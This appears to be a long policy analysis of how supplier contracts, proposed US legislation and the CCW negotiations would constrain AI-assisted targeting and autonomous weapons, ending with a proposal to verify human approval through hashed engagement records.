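Suppose the department wants to use a model to choose vehicles and attack them with drones without an operator's approval. If its contract with the supplier bans autonomous attacks, a new directive would not allow the department to use the model this way. It would have to renegotiate the contract or find another supplier.

A contract that allows any lawful use permits attacks from the start without a person approving each target, as long as the attacks comply with the law of war. This is because no treaty in force expressly requires that approval.

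A promise to follow the law and department policy gives slightly more protection. Under the current Directive 3000.09, the drones would need testing and approval from senior officials. If a revision removed the senior review, the supplier would lose that protection without any change to the contract. The parties could prevent this by tying the clause to the 2023 text, but that would also preserve its exemptions and waiver. A clause that forbids autonomous use only where policy "requires human control" would be weaker still, because the directive does not require human control.

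A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply if an officer approves each vehicle on a list ranked by the model, even if the officer spends only seconds on each one. Anthropic's two exceptions would therefore not have prevented the strikes in Gaza, and probably not the one at Minab. A supplier concerned about weak review would need terms on the evidence an officer must see and the time allowed for review. It would also need a right to inspect the logs, because it could not otherwise check compliance on a classified network.

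### Who should decide

After the D.C. Circuit's April order, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's chief executive. If each supplier imposed its own moral rules, troops might also find during an operation that a tool would not do a lawful task. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, stresses this "operational uncertainty", which he thinks Lin underrated.

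Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. It claims only the right not to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Similarly, a manufacturer can refuse to sell an engine for flights above the altitude at which the engine was tested without taking command of the air force. This comparison fits the weapons restriction well, because Amodei based that restriction on how the model fails, but it fits the surveillance restriction less well, because that one also rested on a judgment about democratic values.

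Thayer agrees that a company may "decline its business", so the remaining disagreement is over whether a company may sell with conditions attached, and what the government may do if it dislikes them. Ending the contract would have met the stated concern about depending on Anthropic. Hegseth went further and told every military contractor to stop dealing with the company, which Anthropic estimated would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A penalty that large could discourage other suppliers from proposing limits.

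The democratic argument is also stronger for Congress than for a defence secretary. Hegseth imposed the any-lawful-use requirement by memorandum, and the Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. If Congress required human approval of each target, an "any lawful use" contract with any supplier would no longer permit its model to attack without that approval.

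## Proposals to put human judgment into US law

By late 2026 members of Congress had proposed several laws on the human role in decisions to use lethal force. A statute binds the president and the defence secretary until Congress changes it, so neither could remove a statutory requirement by signing a new directive.

A statute's effect still depends on its wording, exceptions and enforcement. If Congress requires "appropriate" judgment and leaves the secretary to decide what is appropriate, the secretary can lower the standard without any change to the law. Someone also has to discover a breach and act on it. Neither chamber's leading bill sets a penalty or gives anyone a right to sue, so enforcement would mostly fall to Congress, which can hold hearings and withhold money. For example, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, would withhold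 a quarter of the travel budget of the under secretary for research and engineering until the department delivers a missile defence report required by an earlier act. Congress could attach the same condition to reports on autonomous weapons.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The authorisation act sets defence policy each year. It is the most likely route for any of these proposals because it is one of the few "must-pass" bills in Congress (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft on 10 June by 18 votes to 9 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). A motion to move towards debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July, when it received 50 votes to 46 but needed 60. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212.

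The House and Senate must agree on one text before the act can become law, and there is no sign that either step had happened by 5 December. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a November draft of the Senate's defence spending bill, still cited the authorisation act by its bill number. A late finish would not be unusual. Since fiscal year 1977, the act has become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, which would be mid-November.

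The separate bills on autonomous weapons went to the armed services committees, and none appears to have advanced on its own. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### What the Senate committee approved

The committee's text repeats the directive's requirement that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association, it also requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack. They must have a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, and they must receive adequate monitoring data.

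The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. For a strike like the one at Minab, these records could show whether software had recommended the school from an old database entry and whether an alert had appeared. The records would help only if the rule covered targeting software as well as weapons. A drone's records would also have to be stored off the drone to survive the explosion.

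The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that these systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. A new repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses can reveal a fault before it kills anyone, as those reported after the 1991 Gulf War might have done for Patriot. However, the repository might never include a strike based on an outdated record, because the software would have worked as designed.

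The committee would also ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. The committee's ban would keep the final decision with a person, but it would not prohibit AI from choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A president might have only minutes to decide after a warning of attack. If software had produced that warning, the president could face the same problem as an officer with a machine-made target list, with far greater consequences.

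### The bill behind the committee's text

Most of this language comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced two days before the committee's vote. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and its Republican majority accepted much of his text. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office linked the bill to the department's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards. The committee also drew on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) credits that phrase to Kelly's measure. The Coons-Reed bill does not include the incident repository or the duty to record target selection.

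The Coons-Reed bill would make it department policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while maintaining "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Its definition of an autonomous weapon is close to the directive's, but it omits the directive's exemption for weapons that the army intends to use only with an operator choosing the targets. A drone with an unused autonomous mode would therefore need review, which would close one of the directive's larger gaps.

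The bill's approval requirement is weaker than the directive's, with only one approval at each stage instead of three. The under secretary for research and engineering gives that approval and must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. If the final act followed this model and the department dropped its own additional approvals, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment would lose their power to stop a weapon. The committee's text may avoid this, since the Arms Control Association reports that it would codify the existing review.

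The bill would extend review to prototypes and to AI "capabilities" that are not weapons. It does not define "capability", and it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that ranks buildings as targets could therefore be reviewed as a capability or exempted as a system that is not a weapon. If it counted as a capability, its risk would be assessed by whether it used private data or whether its failure would severely disrupt a mission. Neither criterion covers civilian deaths that might result from ranking the wrong building.

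Approval would last three years, after which a weapon would need another review. A "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon would count as approved too, although a small change to training data can alter how a model behaves. The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review required before fielding, either in response to a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". A "temporary" waiver could last longer than a year, with no maximum. A separate acquisition directive would still require a legal review, but the department can change that directive itself.

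Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate committee's text does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would still apply. A directive cannot excuse officials from a duty that Congress imposes, so the waiver should not apply to reviews that the act requires. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the act that says so.

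### What the rival bills would add

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, known as the HALO Act, covers more of the targeting process. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those whose AI generates, prioritises or recommends targets. Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout* reports that a human commander would have the final say over what an autonomous weapon does. The bill would also require the department to name the people accountable for these weapons and to keep detailed records of how people made decisions and selected targets. It would protect whistleblowers, so an analyst who saw colleagues approving targets in seconds might be able to report it with less risk of retaliation.

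Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, introduced in March, is stricter about exceptions. It would prohibit autonomous lethal force without strict human oversight unless the defence secretary signed a written waiver, according to *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the legislative summary site congress.wiki. The secretary could not delegate that decision. This would make clear who had approved a policy, but it would not prevent a secretary from approving a bad one.

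The House committee's version of the authorisation act would leave more to the department, whose officials would write most of the detailed rules and could later rewrite them. Basumallik and colleagues report that the department would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force.

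### The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act

In July 2026 Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs announced a bipartisan bill that would add a rule on human approval to federal law. In a press release quoted by Axios, Beyer said that no machine should ever have the power "to decide to kill a human being on its own". The bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, is less strict than his statement. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system for an "intentionally lethal purpose".

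The word "or" means that oversight is enough, so an operator who watches a weapon and can stop it might satisfy the rule without approving any target. Because the rule applies to the decision to "use such a system", a commander could argue that launching a drone was that decision, and that nobody had to approve its attack on a truck an hour later. The department might also argue that an attack on a radar station was not intentionally lethal, even if the department expected the crew to die.

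The bill's check on targets is stricter in some ways. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify "any target" using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". If "target" means a particular truck, a drone that finds one after losing its radio link could not comply, because nobody could verify the truck before the strike. The clause would then ban most offensive weapons from choosing their own targets for those five years. If "target" can mean a whole category, such as enemy trucks in a valley, the commander could verify it before launch, and the clause would not impose that ban.

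Axios described the clause as requiring a non-AI source, but data that is "not exclusively" AI-generated could be almost entirely AI-generated. The wording might allow any second source, including another model. The clause also does not require the source to be recent or independent. At Minab, the military database that reportedly still listed the school as part of a base would probably have met the requirement, since people had compiled and maintained it. A better clause would require evidence of the target's current use that did not come from the record or report used to nominate it.

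The bill defines an autonomous weapon but not an "artificial intelligence-enabled system". Its rules apply to any use of force "involving" such a system, which could well include a strike on a target that Maven had recommended. This broad scope is an advantage over the directive, which leaves out most software that only advises people. The bill contains no waiver and would add to the directive without replacing it.

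### Five failures

The table tests the proposals against problems already seen in Gaza, Minab, Zaporizhzhia and Washington.

| Failure | Senate committee text | Coons-Reed bill | Human Authority Act | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried approval | No reported minimum time; records might expose it | No minimum time | Second source may slow approval for five years | Commander has final say; decision records might expose haste |
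| Stale data | Records could show which data the system used | Requires monitoring of data inputs, but no fresh check of each target | An old database entry could pass the check | Records could help investigators afterwards |
| Selection after launch | Requires supervision and a way to intervene | Requires monitoring, with an exception | May prohibit it for five years | Would prohibit it if "final say" applies to each target |
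| Loosened thresholds | No reported limit on civilian harm | No limit on civilian harm | No limit on civilian harm | Whistleblowers might reveal a change |
| Understaffed oversight | New duties for the testing office, no reported staffing minimum | Same duties, no staffing minimum | One report to Congress | Whistleblowers might reveal missing checks |

None of the proposals is known to set a minimum review time. ARI, the group that suggested five seconds, also wants companies to document their models' known failure modes before the department awards a contract. That information could help a reviewer decide which targets need longer than five seconds.

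The Coons-Reed bill places its strongest limits on weapons that choose a target after launch. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" an autonomous weapon, which is impossible once a jammer cuts the link. The secretary could make an exception after finding that an unmonitored weapon is safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives that are continuously supervised. The secretary would also have to notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could object within 30 days. An objection may not be binding, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally cannot override executive decisions without passing a law.

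Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo about the bill that promised human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill has the secretary compare a weapon with supervised weapons instead of setting a fixed threshold. An unmonitored drone might therefore pass because the supervised weapons performed poorly.

The largest gap concerns looser limits on civilian risk. A president or commander could raise the number of civilians a strike may put at risk and still comply with the human-judgment rules in both the Coons-Reed bill and the Human Authority Act. The incident repository would probably not capture the change, because a strike within the new limit would not count as a system failure. The Senate's authorisation bill does contain a section headed "Oversight of Department of Defense rules of engagement".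 A duty to tell Congress promptly when such limits rise would address the gap more directly than another requirement for human judgment.

Staffing is a similar problem. The Coons-Reed bill requires tests "regardless of the acquisition pathway", so the armed services could not avoid them by buying a weapon through a faster route. The extra tests would add work for a testing office that has already lost most of its civilian posts. Without enough staff, the office could meet each requirement on paper but examine each weapon less closely.

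### Speed and defensive weapons

The military objection to new rules is that delay can also kill people. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, according to which "speed wins" and moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Coons and Reed accept part of this argument. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a one-page summary of their bill, Coons's office warns that China and Russia are accelerating their adoption of military AI, but says that "speed must be matched with care".

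The objection is strongest for defence against missiles. If a radar detects ten missiles 30 km away, travelling at 1 km per second, the crew has 30 seconds before they arrive. Approving each interception would leave three seconds per missile, even if the interceptors needed no time to fly. The Human Authority Act therefore exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. The Coons-Reed bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to stop sudden or massed attacks.

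These exemptions would also cover Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The Human Authority Act would exempt missile defences from all its new requirements, including the duty to identify who is responsible for authorising and ending the use of force. Congress could exempt missile defences from approval of each shot but still require a responsible officer to be named, since this can be done before an attack.

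The Coons-Reed bill has a wider exception for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The 2023 directive has a similar exception, but exempt weapons must still meet its rules on human judgment and testing. The bill would free exempt weapons from its main duties on judgment and testing. They would still be subject to the bill's separate ban on lethal autonomous force without appropriate judgment, and to the directive until the department changed it.

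The objection that checks take too long is weaker for planned strikes on buildings, because staff preparing for the first day of a war that their own government will start can check a target's current use beforehand. The Human Authority Act would require a report on how far its procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force, which would help Congress measure their drawbacks. But the department would not have to report how many of the targets in those cases were wrong. If checking a second source stopped a strike on a school, the department might report it only as a delay.

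Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a prescriptive law could expire after one or two years, forcing Congress to review it and keep it up to date. Detailed testing rules may need that flexibility. But if the basic duty of human judgment expired too, a deadlock in Congress would leave the defence secretary to decide again whether to require it.

### What counts as appropriate

Critics object that the Senate text still does not explain what human judgment requires. NOTUS reports that the text bans attacks without "appropriate levels" of judgment but gives no detail on what that judgment would look like. The Arms Control Association also points out that the directive's phrase lacks a clear definition, but credits the committee with trying to elaborate on it.

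The Coons-Reed bill divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels based on the danger a weapon would pose if it failed. At Level 1 the risk to life or safety would be little or none, and at Level 2 it would be moderate or high. The bill does not specify for either level what a person must know, how long they should spend on a target or whether they may refuse. A loitering munition over a town would clearly be at Level 2, but the bill does not explain how its operator's work should differ from that of someone supervising a Level 1 weapon.

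The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" helps with accountability by identifying who should answer for a strike, but it does not ensure that this person can judge the strike beforehand. A commander could accept full responsibility for bombing a building after seeing only an address and a score. In a related point about the Human Authority Act, Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that the answer cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

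Defending a ship under attack and carrying out a planned strike on a town need different levels of judgment, as supporters of a flexible standard rightly argue, but Congress could still set a minimum for each. For a planned strike on a building, it could require that the approving officer see recent evidence of how the building is used and be free to reject the target without another officer's permission. A defence secretary could add to these requirements, but would find them harder to reinterpret than the word "appropriate".

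## The attempt to agree international rules

A US statute would bind only American forces. Since 2014 governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. By November 2026 a majority of states at the CCW's review conference wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement, but the conference agreed only to draft a text by 2028 and left open whether it will be legally binding.

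### A convention that needs everyone's agreement

States add a protocol to the CCW for each type of weapon they regulate. It has five, and each binds only the states that join it. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the convention has 128 parties and that 111 states had joined its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. States agreed to ban those lasers before armies had used them, so the protocol is a natural precedent for autonomous weapons.

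The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties did adopt a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing explosives after the fighting.

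According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then created a standing Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording let governments that opposed a treaty help draft elements that might go into one.

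In den Bosch merged the states' proposals into a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### Which weapons the draft covers

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person sets the target parameters beforehand, so the description covers a drone programmed to attack any transmitter of a certain type.

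The final report changed "can" to "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The report's definition is broader than that of US Directive 3000.09, under which the army's intended use can make a weapon with that capability semi-autonomous.

According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the report also excludes a weapon from the definition when the people planning or carrying out the attack decide on the timing and on the specific target or "specific group of targets". The chair said that this meant a group they had identified themselves, such as a particular formation, rather than a category from which the weapon selects targets. The word "specific", a late suggestion, matters because "group" alone could have covered every armoured vehicle in a valley.

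It is harder to tell how the two parts apply to a drone whose autonomous mode the army leaves switched off. The drone can attack autonomously, but a person chooses each target and the moment of attack. The rules would probably start to matter when someone switched the mode on.

Software that only proposes targets, such as Lavender, the Gospel and Maven, almost certainly falls outside the definition because it does not engage them. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still intervened, and the definition sets no minimum for how much an intervention must involve. If software passed targets straight to a weapon without anyone approving them, the software and the weapon together might count as one autonomous system.

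The December text directs states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", but only for autonomous weapons. The clause has some use, because a commander can trust such a weapon too much when deciding to launch it. It would not have applied to the officers reviewing names in Gaza or to the staff who prepared the strike on Minab.

### Control, prohibitions and limits

The central clause of the December text reads "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law. It combines the American term "judgment" with the campaigners' term "control", and uses the British term "context-appropriate" instead of "meaningful", which campaigners wanted. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye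 stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

Most of the prohibitions in the December text restate existing law. They cover attacks on civilians and weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. One more specific clause prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", though only as the law of war already requires.

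The limits on each operation were recommendations, introduced by "should". States should:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects";
- make sure they can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- prevent the software from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.

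These are the right things to limit, but the text gives no figures, so it could allow a very large area or a very long search. "Military objects" could also include a house that the enemy uses as a command post. The ICRC's proposed limit to military objectives by nature would exclude such a house. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of the final report, states should limit operations "appropriately" and make shutdown possible where feasible. An army facing heavy jamming could argue that shutdown was not feasible.

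The report lost other material late in the negotiations. At a preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had gone, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC found that the group had mostly confirmed general principles because it could not agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions. A ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. The ICRC also still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

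In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations. That seems fair for the report's definition, which settles a question that had divided states for years, but the hardest decisions on prohibitions remained.

### What states wanted in November

Counts of the states in favour vary because they measure different things. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states ready to negotiate from the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March. Halfway through the November conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign counted 130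 supporters worldwide.

The largest figure comes from the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. On 29 October it voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations on an instrument. A year earlier, a draft General Assembly resolution had asked them only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". But an instrument need not be binding, so voting for the 2026 resolution did not necessarily mean supporting a treaty.

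The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that states should choose their own methods of control. The United States proposed a non-binding document in a paper of 4 November. It argued that states could update such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

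China abstained. It had welcomed the experts' report and said it supported developing rules within the convention under a mandate acceptable to all. That position allows for a treaty but does not commit China to one. India's position is less clear. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in October 2026.

Some governments outside that group of five were also cautious. Türkiye said the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Japan had told the UN in 2024 that it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding provisions. The United Kingdom asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, and did not say in its September statement whether the result should be binding.

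Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal, which was to produce a draft protocol within a year. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a slower version with a 2028 deadline, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
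| Seven-state proposal | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Slower protocol proposal | New protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda the same day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold, who favours a treaty, says the wording of the mandate then weakened in closed meetings. By Thursday evening the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".

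On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night the proposal changed to a protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, under the text, the experts were still to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Both had been removed by half past three, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

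According to 日本時事新聞, which draws on the adopted document on the UN's website, the experts must now set out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, consider measures to help states comply, and examine whether the law needs codifying and developing. They must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties that November, and the group will report to them in 2028. It will meet for 20 days over two years, but the seven states wanted more days than that for 2027 alone.

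The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, while AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), published in The New Indian Express, reported progress towards an agreement. Both are partly right. The conference endorsed the September elements, and the experts must now write the instrument itself, which is more than the 2023 mandate required. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". But the experts must adopt their report by consensus, and the parties would then have to agree to make the text binding. Russia or the United States could block a protocol at either stage.

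### A protocol, a separate treaty or a declaration

A CCW protocol would take years to enter into force even if no state blocked it. The parties could adopt one in late 2028 at the earliest, and twenty states would then have to accept it before it took effect. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, and at that pace a protocol on autonomous weapons would apply from about 2031.

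The advantage of this route is that the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all take part in the talks. They would not have to join the resulting protocol, though, and a government could help to weaken it, let it pass and then decline to ratify it.

After the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for states to take the issue elsewhere. A group of governments could hold its own conference, as Canada and others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which they completed in about 14 months. Alternatively, the General Assembly could start negotiations or adopt a treaty by majority vote. The closest precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted by vote in 2013, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference.

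A majority of countries could agree on stricter rules, including the ban on targeting people, but the countries most likely to use autonomous weapons might not join. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In 2025, under pressure from the war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave it. Countries that fear a Russian attack may be just as reluctant to give up autonomous weapons if Russia keeps them.

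Such a treaty would still be useful if some states refused to join. It would bind its members' armies and could stop their companies from supplying prohibited weapons. States that refuse at first may also join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote. Russia calls any forum outside the CCW counterproductive. If supporters prepared a separate treaty while the Geneva talks continued, Russia and the United States would have a reason to compromise before 2028, because blocking the protocol would no longer prevent a treaty.

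This course may not win a majority, even though 163 governments voted for the October resolution. That resolution asked the CCW's parties to negotiate, and some of the governments that voted for it may be unwilling to negotiate outside the CCW.

Non-binding declarations are the quickest option. The United States launched one on the military use of AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support software, so it applies to an officer working from a machine-made target list, whom the CCW draft does not cover. States are expected to train the people who use or approve military AI to guard against automation bias. But a government can abandon the declaration as easily as it can rewrite its own policy, and no state has a legal claim against another that ignores it.

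### Can anyone check the software?

Opponents of a treaty can point out that nobody could verify compliance, because a software update can remove the need for an operator's approval after an inspector has left. Armies also have good reason to keep the code secret, because an enemy that knew how a drone recognises tanks could disguise its tanks. Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the experts' report required states to share source code or training data.

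One answer is that rules on the conduct of war can be useful without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the December text proposes none for autonomous weapons. Under that text, each state would review its own weapons, investigate incidents and punish violations, and sharing information about weapons reviews would be voluntary. This is a weak safeguard when the state under suspicion investigates itself, as the unpublished report on Minab illustrates, and it does little to reassure a government that fears its enemy will cheat.

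States could also base some rules on what outsiders can observe. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell from the wreckage that the Russian drones had no antennas for contacting an operator. A treaty could require every long-range attack drone to carry a working command link and a device that disarms it after a set time, and captured drones would then provide evidence of violations. Inspecting drones can expose some violations but cannot confirm compliance, because an antenna does not prove that a person chose the target.

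Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more direct check in 2013, in a paper for the researchers' association ICRAC. An army would record each engagement, including what the operator saw and when they approved the attack. It would keep the record secret but deposit a cryptographic hash of it with a treaty organisation. The hash is a short code computed from the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from it, but changing a single character of the record produces a different code.

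If another state later accused the army of letting a drone choose its own target, inspectors could request the record of that strike and recompute its hash. If the result matched the deposited hash, the army had not altered the record since the deposit. The inspectors would not need the targeting software or the records of any other strike.

The method cannot show that a record was true when the army made it, and an army could leave out a strike. A missing record would be suspicious if the treaty required one for every attack and wreckage showed that the attack took place. The same system could cover decision-support software if armies also deposited hashes of their reviewers' decision logs, but states would first have to agree to include that software in the rules.
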